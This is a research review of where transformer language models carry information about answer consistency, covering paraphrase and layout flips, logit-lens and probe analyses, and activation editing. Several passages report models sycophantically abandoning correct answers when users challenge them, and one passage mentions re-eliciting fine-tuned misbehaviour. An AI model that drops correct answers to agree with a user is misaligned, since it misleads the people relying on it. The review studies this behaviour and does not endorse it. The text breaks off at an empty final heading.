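# Where transformer language models carry information about the consistency of their outputs

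## Consistency, layers, components and token positions

Large language models are neural networks that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Nearly all current ones use the transformer, a 2017 design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. These models often answer the same question differently when only its presentation changes. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what machines can do that humans cannot, with five options that included "perform work", "answering questions" and "fly". They laid the question out in four ways that differed only in capital letters and spaces around the labels "Question" and "Options". GPT-4o chose "fly" under one layout, "answering questions" under another and "perform work" under the other two.

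The wording of the question never changed, so the difference in layout changed the model's choice somewhere between prompt and answer. To find the layer, the part of that layer and the word of the prompt where this happened, researchers need access to the model's internal numbers, which OpenAI does not release for GPT-4o. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from models with downloadable weights, most of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

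### Consistency, correctness and confidence

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency; some definitions in use contradict each other. In the behavioural sense, which is the one that matters for locating a change, consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer across equivalent prompts, repeated turns of a conversation or repeated samples, whether or not the answer is right. A meaning-preserving change is an edit to a prompt's wording, format or names that should leave the answer the same. An answer flip is a change of answer after such an edit or after a follow-up turn.

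A model can be consistently wrong. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put each question of a multiple-choice knowledge test to several models ten times. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a low temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B picked the same option at least nine times out of ten on 98% of the questions, and that option was wrong on 18% of all questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. An internal signal of consistency therefore doesn't show that an answer is true, and it would miss a growing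 share of the remaining errors in larger models.

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, both on the original wordings and when they took the majority result across paraphrases. Yet the grade changed on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. Some of those changes were only between "incorrect" and "not attempted", two of the three possible grades. But comparing grades also misses some inconsistency, because two different wrong answers get the same grade.

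Confidence is harder to separate from consistency, partly because researchers often use agreement between samples as a measure of confidence. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) also counts the stability of answers under rewording as a sign of confidence, alongside the probabilities the model assigns to its next words (for example, the gap between the two most likely). Of these signs, only the probabilities are not themselves measures of consistency, so only they can be usefully compared with it. In the format study, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its answer had a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.67 with consistency in 13 of 17 settings, so confidence helps predict consistency but is a poor substitute for measuring it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered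 correctly in all 30 samples. After they added wrong answers from simulated peers to the prompt, accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8%. Some change is expected, because adding misleading context does not preserve the prompt's meaning, but the result shows that perfect agreement between samples was a poor guide to the model's answers in another context.

The evidence on stated confidence is weaker than it looks, because the score used to measure calibration largely reflects accuracy. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100, then added that number to the score for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. GPT-5.2 averaged +42.7 per question, which Saadat and Nemzer count as moderately good calibration, yet asking it "Are you sure?" cut its correct answers from 133 to 67 out of 200. A model that always claimed 100 would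 average +33 with 133 correct answers and +69 with Gemini 3 Pro's 169, which is almost exactly what Gemini 3 Pro scored.

### Prompts, turns and samples

Conflicting outputs from equivalent prompts are the cleanest case for studying where a model carries information about consistency, because the researcher controls the only difference between two runs. The value of the comparison depends largely on whether the prompts really are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, discarded those too close to the original wording, and kept only those that passed two automatic checks of meaning. Human annotators then judged that both versions were the same request in 92% to 98% of a sample of pairs. Although the models always produced the most likely next word, which removes deliberate randomness, up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

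Repeated turns differ because the second prompt also contains the first answer and the user's reply, so a flip need not be a fault. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by presenting an argument for a wrong option after a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. When the same argument came with a note that the model itself had written it earlier, every model flipped more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. These rates count only changes from right to wrong.

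Models seem to change wrong answers to correct ones less often than the reverse, though the findings differ. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversational question answering, a challenge with no content makes models abandon correct answers, while neither challenging nor re-asking corrects wrong ones. On mathematics and reasoning questions, however, Saadat and Nemzer found that Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven answers and changed two from right to wrong after being asked "Are you sure?" The difference may arise because a model can work out a mathematical answer again in the second turn but cannot recover a forgotten fact that way.

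Repeated sampling runs the same prompt several times and relies on randomness to vary the output. Outputs can differ even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct texts in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, though distinct texts may still contain the same answer. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, trace the effect to rounding. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on what else they are computing, and a different order gives a slightly different sum. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, so the model's choice is most likely to change when two options have similar probabilities.

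Two samples from one prompt share the same internal states, apart from rounding, until sampling first picks different tokens for them. No layer or prompt position can therefore hold the difference between them. The states may, however, hold information about how widely the possible answers spread. The usual measure of that spread is semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled answers after grouping those that mean the same.

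### Pairwise and setwise consistency

Kang and colleagues measure consistency in two ways. Pairwise consistency is 1 if the answers ŷⱼ and ŷₖ to two equivalent prompts j and k are the same and 0 otherwise, and it can be averaged over many pairs. Setwise consistency is 1 only if all the answers to a set of equivalent prompts are the same.

Average pairwise consistency and setwise consistency can differ widely for the same result. Kang and colleagues toggled three features of the layout (a space before the label, capitals in the label, a space after the colon), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 variants of each question. Suppose that seven variants produce answer B and one produces C. Of the 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of variants, 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 agree, so average pairwise consistency is 21/28 = 0.75, but setwise consistency is 0. If the answers had split four against four, pairwise consistency would drop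 to 12/28, or 0.43, and setwise consistency would still be 0.

Setwise consistency is the same as pairwise consistency when there are only two variants. It also gets harder to achieve as the set grows, since each new variant may disagree, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists one measure that might use ten prompts or five random seeds and another that uses 15 paraphrases. Pinhanez and colleagues' rule of nine matching answers in ten is less strict than a setwise test. A question that just passes has 36 agreeing pairs out of 45, a pairwise consistency of 0.8, but would fail the setwise test.

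### Inside the transformer

A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then go through the layers, of which there are usually a few dozen. A layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It adds to it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, write the update as two sums, which in slightly simpler notation are:

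a = x + (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_J)

x′ = a + m

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, h₁ to h_J are the outputs of its J attention heads, and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small network that transforms one vector at a time. The result x′ enters the next layer. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

Because every step is an addition, the last vector equals the first one plus the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP blocks along the way. It is therefore meaningful to ask what a single component contributed, where a component is an attention head, an attention block (all the heads in a layer) or an MLP block. These contributions are not independent, because what a later component adds depends on what earlier ones added to the residual stream.

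Only attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the residual stream. An MLP block processes each position separately. So if capitalizing the label "QUESTION" changes the answer, some attention head must have carried the effect from that token to the position where the model produces the answer.

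Many studies examine only the last token of the prompt. In the models covered here, no position can draw on later ones, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt, and the model computes the first token of its answer from that token's final vector. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the state there as "a summary representation of the entire prompt". But the architecture doesn't guarantee a full summary at every layer. At a middle layer, the detail that will decide the answer may still be at an earlier token, until an attention head in a later layer copies it to the last one.

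Models differ in their number of layers, so layer numbers are not directly comparable between them. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, makes comparison easier. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. But the architecture does not require two models to perform the same computations at the same relative depth.

### Decodable, used and controllable

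The statement "the information is in layer 15" can mean three things. First, it can mean that an observer can recover the information from the states at layer 15. Researchers test this by comparing internal states directly or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. Second, it can mean that the model uses the information at layer 15 to produce its answer. Researchers test this by intervening during a run. Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero or to an average, and activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. If the answer changes, it depended on what was removed or replaced. Third, it can mean that changing the information at layer 15 changes the output as intended. Researchers test this by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations during a run. Steering can push the network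 into states that it would never reach by itself, so success does not prove that the model normally relies on the direction of that vector.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a signal in Gemma 3 4B that they could decode but not use to control the model's bets. They gave the model stories about gains and losses that were either still open or already settled, a distinction that affects how much risk people take. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction at layer 18 that separated open from settled cases, including in new prompts. When they steered along this direction while the model chose a bet, the median change in the bet was zero at all five strengths, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered. When the model instead had to label a case as open or settled, strong steering raised the share of "settled" labels from 14% to 20%.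 They steered at only one layer and one token position, so the choice of bet may still depend on the same information elsewhere.

A probe can succeed at almost every layer even when intervening works best at a single layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, reached perfect accuracy at all 32 layers. Intervening had its largest effect at layer 5, a relative depth of 0.16, but the probe's scores did not distinguish that layer from the others.

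A direction can also control a model's output without the model depending on it entirely. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that reliably switches the language in which a model writes. Removing it did not completely erase the language's identity, so the model must carry that information in other ways too. The best layer for steering varied with the model and the pair of languages.

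*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tests Llama-3.2-3B on five equivalent wordings of a counting instruction for which the right answer was 10. The original wording produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced 10. The study tracked the count across layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer's state as if it were the final layer's. Just before layer 26, the leading number was 10 for the original wording and for one of the two that ended correctly. It was 8 for the other three, including the other wording that ended correctly. The leading number therefore matched the final answer for only three of the five wordings. Since identical states would have led to identical answers, the states for the two wordings that showed a 10 must already have differed in something other than the leading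 number. The study places the trigger for the wrong answer before layer 26.

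## Comparing internal states across equivalent prompts

The simplest way to look for where an answer flip originates is to run two equivalent prompts through the same model, record the last token's state after every layer, and measure how much the two states differ at each layer. Researchers use the last token partly because paraphrases rarely have the same number of tokens, so most other positions have no obvious counterpart. They then check, over many pairs of prompts, whether pairs with larger internal differences more often produce different answers.

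Equivalent prompts can change the probability of a model's answer without changing the answer, and a count of flips would miss many of these changes. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four versions of a kinetic-energy problem that differed only in the floor area of the laboratory. The model answered 36 joules each time, but the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 lower with the largest floor than with the smallest, which means its probability fell to about 36% of the original. Over 140 such sets, the log-probability of the right answer dropped by at least 0.5 in half of the sets for this model and in 23% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

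### Vector distance

The usual measure of the difference between the two prompts' states at the same layer, h_A and h_B, is the Euclidean distance ‖h_A − h_B‖. It counts differences in every direction, including directions that don't affect the answer.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, worked out how the distance limits the change in output. For small differences, approximately,

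|log p(y | h_B) − log p(y | h_A)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖h_B − h_A‖

Here y is the answer token and g is the gradient of y's log-probability with respect to the state. The two sides are equal only when the difference between the states points along the gradient. A difference at right angles to the gradient has almost no effect on the log-probability, however large it is.

Liu and Chu combined 12 prompt templates with questions from several datasets and tested 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. On science questions, the distance in Llama-3.2-3B grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, while the gradient shrank. Their product, the upper bound, rose with depth in every model. This rise is weak evidence about where models carry information about consistency, because a pair of prompts has the same final difference in log-probability whichever layer the calculation starts from. A bound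 that rises with depth is therefore looser in later layers. Liu and Chu also found that, within each model family, models with a higher average bound were less consistent, but each family contributed only two or three models.

The distance between internal states depends on tokens as well as meaning. In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typing errors moved the states further than stray spaces, capitals or punctuation did, and replacing words with synonyms moved them least. Their explanation is that a typing error breaks a familiar word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

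### The logit lens

The logit lens gives a reading in terms of answers instead of distances. At the end of a normal run, the model normalizes the final state and multiplies it by its output matrix W_U, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to the state h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

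p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to setting the later layers' contributions to zero.

To follow a flip, a researcher can compare the right answer's token with the wrong one's. The denominator of the softmax is the same for both, so it cancels:

log p_ℓ(right) − log p_ℓ(wrong) = (u_right − u_wrong) · norm(h_ℓ)

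where u_right and u_wrong are the two tokens' vectors in W_U. This preference depends on the state along a single direction. Suppose, leaving normalization aside, that states have two coordinates and the direction is the first one. The states (1, 10) and (1, −10) are 20 apart and give the same preference. The states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are only 2 apart and give opposite ones.

### Eight layouts of the same question

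The most detailed study of distance and consistency is Kang and colleagues' work on prompt layout. They put questions on common sense, science, general facts, school mathematics and law into their eight layouts and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They examined the internal states of two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which both have 32 layers. Varying the task and the use of worked examples and step-by-step reasoning gave 17 settings for each of these two models.

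Consistency across layouts varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave different answers across the eight layouts on 9% of the science questions when the prompt contained no worked examples, and on 84% when it contained four. Layout hardly affected the three graduate students who answered true-or-false questions in all eight layouts. Two were inconsistent on at most 1.3% of the questions. The third was inconsistent on 16%, but was even less consistent when the layout stayed the same, at 24%.

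At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the states for commonsense questions clustered separately by layout, and a linear probe identified the layout with over 99% accuracy. Kang and colleagues see this as a failure to separate form from meaning. In the same setting, however, the model gave the same answer to 90% of the questions across all eight layouts. The final state can therefore clearly encode the layout even when the answer is consistent.

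For each layer, they then correlated the distance between two layouts' states with pairwise consistency. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation in the best layer ranged from −0.31 to −0.64 across settings, so layouts with more distant states agreed less often. The best layer fell between 10 and 18 in 11 of the 17 settings, roughly a third to just over half of the way through the network. The other six ranged from layer 0 to layer 29. The pattern was weaker in Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Only five of its 17 best layers fell between 10 and 18, about as many as expected by chance, though eight fell between 16 and 21. The average correlation was slightly positive in one of its settings.

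Kang and colleagues propose that layout affects the model's internal state, which in turn affects its answer, and they support this with two further correlations. They counted how many of the three layout features differed between two variants. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this count correlated with the distance between states at 0.64 to 0.92 in the best layer, and with pairwise consistency at −0.40 or stronger in 12 of the 17 settings. But the same correlations would appear if larger layout changes moved the middle-layer state and also changed the answer by some other route. On commonsense questions without examples, the count predicted agreement almost as well (−0.50) as distance did in the best layer (−0.60), and better than distance did in the average layer (−0.33). Distance may therefore predict agreement largely because it reflects the number of changed features. Comparing pairs with the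 same number of changed features would help test this.

The p-values that Kang and colleagues report for the count match a sample size of 28, the number of pairs among eight layouts. This implies that each data point is an average over all the questions in a task. The analysis can therefore show which pairs of layouts disagree most often, but not which questions will get different answers. The association does not seem to be specific to those eight layouts, since the correlation between distance and consistency on commonsense questions was −0.71 with 32 layouts, some of which used indentation or bulleted lists.

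### Paraphrases that turn right answers wrong

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to paraphrases. They trained a model with reinforcement learning to reword factual questions so that the meaning stays the same but another model answers wrongly. The answering model, Qwen2.5-3B, always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not cause the change. Among simple factual questions it had answered correctly, a single paraphrase produced a wrong answer in 40% of cases, and at least one of five did in 87%. These rates include only changes from right to wrong on paraphrases that a judge model accepted as equivalent. On another set of questions, the judge accepted 87% of single paraphrases and human annotators accepted 83% in a smaller sample, so a few of the counted failures may come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning.

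Yu and colleagues plotted the model's preference between the right and wrong answer tokens at each layer for a few of these failures. In one case the right answer was "Greek", but two different paraphrases led to "film" and "English". In another, the right answer was "Spanish", but a paraphrase led to "unknown". The preferences were similar for the original prompt and the paraphrase in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the preference shifted towards the right answer for the original and towards the wrong one for the paraphrase.

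Part of this pattern follows from the choice of cases. The model answered the original correctly and the paraphrase incorrectly, so the two preferences had to end on opposite sides of zero. Their late separation is the informative part. A few examples cannot establish how common late separation is, and Yu and colleagues offer them as diagnostic evidence, not as proof of a cause.

They also measured distances at layer 18 of 36, after feeding each question back into the model together with its answer. Paraphrases that led to errors were further from the original than those that did not. This comparison is partly circular, because the input included the answer, and the two answers differ by definition when a paraphrase fails.

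### Why one measure peaks in the middle and the other near the output

Kang and colleagues point to middle layers and Yu and colleagues to later ones, but both can be right because the two studies measure different quantities. A correlation that peaks at layer 13 means that the distance between states there best predicts which layouts will disagree, though the states may differ more at other layers. The logit lens preference reflects a difference between states only when that difference lies along the direction that separates the two answer tokens. A difference that will decide the answer can therefore be present at layer 13 but not affect the preference until later layers convert it to that direction.

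Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, offers evidence that states carry the answer in directions other than those the logit lens reads. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers and averaged the last-token states for each answer into a centroid. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of states nearest the centroid of the answer the model gave rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, close to where Kang and colleagues' correlations usually peak in the same model. Late in the network, the share was 94% for both original and reworded questions. It stayed at 94% after Rana removed the directions the logit lens reads, which are the output directions of all the answer names.

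Work on multiple-choice questions also suggests that the final choice comes late. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a trained version of the lens on four models and found that the valid options usually reach the top ranks in the first half of the network, while the choice among them settles in the second half. To check this, the researchers copied a state from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a late one.

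Differences between the models may also explain some of the gap. The jump Rana measured came at a relative depth of 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Yu and colleagues' cases come from a smaller Qwen2.5 model. Separating the effect of the measure from that of the model would require applying both measures to the same model and prompts.

The best layer also depends on the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests which new system prompts bring back behaviour that Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned to show, either misbehaviour or writing in capitals. Similarity between the model's states under the new prompt and the training prompt predicted broad misbehaviour best at layer 16 in the 7B model and layer 32 in the 14B model, about 60 to 70% of the way through the layers. It predicted writing in capitals best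 at the last layer or the one before it. Depth matters even when simply comparing framings. In *StateSwap* (2026), the states for different framings were mixed in early layers, clearly separate in middle layers and less separate in late layers.

### Cause, scale and the choice of layer

Distances and lens readings don't establish a cause, since both involve only observing a run. Liu and Chu instead overwrote one prompt's state with the other's at a chosen layer. In Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average difference in log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three quarters. The difference between the states therefore affects the output. The effect grows with depth, but this doesn't show that the later layers are the source of the difference, because copying the final state would by definition remove all of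 it.

Raw distances are hard to compare between layers because the vectors generally grow longer with depth. Liu and Chu concluded that language models disperse equivalent prompts, while an image classifier they trained grouped images of the same class. But they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 and left the language models' vectors at full length. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so much of the language models' growth in distance to 70 may reflect longer vectors. Rana measured the spread between answers relative to the spread within each answer. This ratio rose 16- to 25-fold from the layer where it was lowest to the layer where it was highest, which looks more like clustering.

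Rank correlations avoid part of this problem. If every vector in a layer doubled in length, the order of the distances would not change, so Kang and colleagues' correlation for that layer would stay the same. But the few coordinates with very large values can still dominate a distance and so affect rank correlations. Rana dealt with these coordinates by rescaling the 128 directions in which the states vary most, so that each counted equally.

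The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores an answer in the same directions as the last layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that this often fails. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, because it systematically favoured certain tokens. Comparing two prompts at the same layer largely cancels a constant bias of this kind, but not a change of directions. The similar early preferences in Yu and colleagues' cases may therefore mean either that the states had not yet separated or that the lens could not detect the separation.

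Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, trains a linear map and an offset for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. How much this matters varies:

- In a 12-layer model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that the plain lens predicted the next token correctly 3% of the time after the first layer and the tuned lens 9%, with no difference at the last layer.
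- On yes-or-no questions, an exploratory check in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that the choice of lens made little difference to its results.

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, it also tends to err in the other direction, skipping ahead to the answer and missing intermediate steps. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) attributes this criticism to the creators of the newer Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens multiplies the state by a matrix that approximates the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final state. If that matrix left the state unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the Jacobian lens is still noisy in early layers and is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

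Choosing the best of 32 layers after seeing the results inflates the correlation. Averaged over all layers, Kang and colleagues' correlations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranged from −0.11 to −0.46, against −0.31 to −0.64 in the best layers. With 28 pairs, a correlation needs to be about −0.38 to be significant at the 5% level, and in six of the 17 settings even the best layer's correlation was weaker than that. This test is also too lenient, because the pairs share layouts and the best layer was chosen from 32. In 11 of the 17 settings, the best layer was between 10 and 18. That clustering is harder to attribute to selection, since chance would place only about five there, although the settings overlap and are not independent tests. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report the correlation on another.

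## Probes that predict disagreement between prompts and between turns

Where a distance counts every direction, a linear probe learns from labelled examples which ones matter. Its most common form, logistic regression, computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is an activation (for example the last token's state after layer 12), w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, b is an offset, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples with one label, such as "the model changed its answer", and low for the others. The language model itself stays as it was.

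### From one probe to a map

A probe's score means little unless it comes from examples left out of training. Activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so with few examples some direction will separate almost any set of labels. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They challenged the model's correct answers to trivia questions and looked for a direction that separated the cases where it switched to a wrong answer from those where it kept the correct one. In a pilot with 52 cases and 1,536 coordinates, the difference between the two groups' average activations reached an AUROC of 0.81. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But that score came from the same 52 cases used to compute the direction. When they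 left out all the cases from one question at a time and scored them with a direction computed from the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Leaving out single cases would not have been enough, because each question came with up to four kinds of challenge, so its cases were near copies of one another.

Preparing the data can also leak information, so *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses only the training examples to fit the rescaling of the activations and their compression from 2,048 coordinates to 16.

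Training a separate probe on each layer shows how accuracy varies with depth, and training one on each attention head shows how it varies between heads. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained probes on each head to distinguish true from false answers. The best head, in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the held-out examples correctly, while many heads in each layer did no better than chance. As with correlations, picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates its score. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found an inflation of about 0.02 and avoided it by choosing the layer using only the training data.

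### Agreement between paraphrases

Yang and colleagues mapped agreement between paraphrases in Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. For each classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, they had GPT-4 rewrite the instruction in 30 ways. They combined 24 of these instructions with each training sentence, giving 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs of equivalent prompts per sentence. They ran the model on the prompts and labelled each pair by whether the two answers matched. GPT-4 judged whether answers to open questions matched. They then sampled 250 pairs that agreed and 250 that disagreed, so guessing would score 50%.

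For each head and each MLP block, a linear classifier predicted agreement from the component's outputs at the last token of both prompts, joined into one vector. Each classifier was trained on 400 pairs and tested on the other 100. The components with high accuracy clustered between layers 11 and 32, a relative depth of about 0.34 to 1. In the early layers, accuracy stayed near 50%.

With 100 test pairs, the accuracy of a useless probe has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The map covers 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, and the best of 1,056 useless probes would reach about 66% by luck. A single component with high probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence, but a cluster of them across many layers is much harder to explain by luck. Yang and colleagues also suggest that heads matter more than MLP blocks, because most of the components they selected for editing were heads. But the model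 has 32 times as many heads as MLP blocks, so most of the selected components would be heads even if both kinds were equally informative.

Joining the two vectors also limits what these probes can detect, because a linear probe can only add a score for the first prompt to a score for the second. Suppose that a head's output encodes nothing but the model's answer: x is +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" under the first prompt, and y does the same for the second. The probe computes s(x, y) = ux + vy + b, so

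s(1, 1) + s(−1, −1) = 2b = s(1, −1) + s(−1, 1)

The probe can separate agreement from disagreement only if both scores on the left are positive and both on the right are negative, which is impossible. It can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. High accuracy therefore probably depends on a feature of the individual prompts, such as a sentence that is hard to classify or an instruction that often produces odd answers. It could also arise if one answer accounted for most of the agreeing pairs.

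Probes can score at chance in early layers even if the components' outputs differ between paraphrases, because those differences may not predict whether the answers will agree. The probes also read only the last token, which the effect of the instruction's wording may not have reached in those layers. Yang and colleagues conclude from the chance-level scores that the early components process paraphrases identically, but this doesn't follow.

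### Shifting the components on the map

To test the map, Yang and colleagues edited the outputs of the highest-scoring components while the model ran. For each component, they subtracted the average output over all training pairs from the average over the consistent pairs, multiplied the result by 5 and added it to the component's output. About half the pairs were consistent, so the overall average lies about midway between the consistent and inconsistent averages, and the edit shifts each output by about 2.5 times the gap between them.

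RobustMRPC, one of their test sets, asks whether two sentences mean the same. The results were:

| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 67.15 | 5.36 |
| Top components shifted | 68.62 | 4.47 |
| Random components shifted | 61.51 | 10.86 |
| Top components shifted in random directions | 64.46 | 6.20 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.14 | 2.40 |

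On RobustMRPC's 408 test cases, the edit gained six correct answers, while shifting random components lost 23. Most of the difference between editing located and random components comes from the damage done by the random edit. The edit helped more on yes-or-no reading questions, raising accuracy from 46.40% to 57.50% and reducing the standard deviation from 10.55 to 5.10. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples raised accuracy on those questions to 81.80%. On RobustMRPC, fine-tuning took 2.80 hours of GPU time, compared with 0.12 hours for the edit.

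A smaller standard deviation doesn't guarantee more consistent answers, since accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. The edit also adds the same vectors for every prompt, so it could reduce the variation by pushing the model towards one of the two answers. Comparing how often the model gave each answer before and after the edit would show whether this happened.

The control with random components is less informative than it looks. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the recipe that Yang and colleagues had adapted from *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used probes to pick 16 heads in Alpaca-7B associated with truthful answers, then shifted the heads' outputs along the difference between average activations. This worked far better than the same procedure on 16 random sets of 16 heads. But when they instead trained the best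 possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well as the selected ones. They also edited single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had a high probe score.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the averages explain the first result. Where a probe finds little difference between two groups, the estimated difference in their averages is mostly noise, so a shift based on it works badly. The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' control, because they computed the shifts from the same activations that determined the ranking. Their experiment shows that probe scores help choose where this type of shift will work, but a better edit might also work elsewhere.

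*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the related point that a successful edit at a suggested place doesn't by itself show that editing there is necessary or the best option, or that edits work better where localization is stronger. In Yang and colleagues' study, fine-tuning did better on four of the five test sets without using the map.

### From prediction to cause

Yang and colleagues assume that components which "behave similarly" to the whole model cause its inconsistency. In practice, a component "behaves similarly" if its output predicts whether the model's answers agree. But a component's output can predict inconsistency without causing it if both depend on something earlier in the network. The residual stream makes this likely, because once an early component has added a signal, every later head and MLP block receives it and may pass it on in its own output, whether or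 not that output affects the answer. If the signal arose around layer 11 and later components copied it, we would expect a wide band of accurate probes from that layer onwards.

Direct tests on other behaviours confirm that a probe can predict a behaviour from features that have little influence on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations at layer 20 into thousands of features. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features near the top of both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that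 ranked high only for alignment changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Alignment with the probe was therefore better than chance at finding influential features, but most of the features that aligned closely had little effect.

A low probe score doesn't rule out influence either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing the states at certain middle-layer positions changed the count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the objects' positions, but replacing those states no longer changed the prediction. If language models behave the same way, the early layers at 50% in Yang and colleagues' map could still affect consistency.

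Even an influential component may suppress the information it encodes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies models that give up a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several of the attention heads involved strongly encoded the original, correct answer, and the study concludes that they suppress it. From the probe scores alone, one might have guessed that these heads preserve the answer.

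### A change of answer on the next turn

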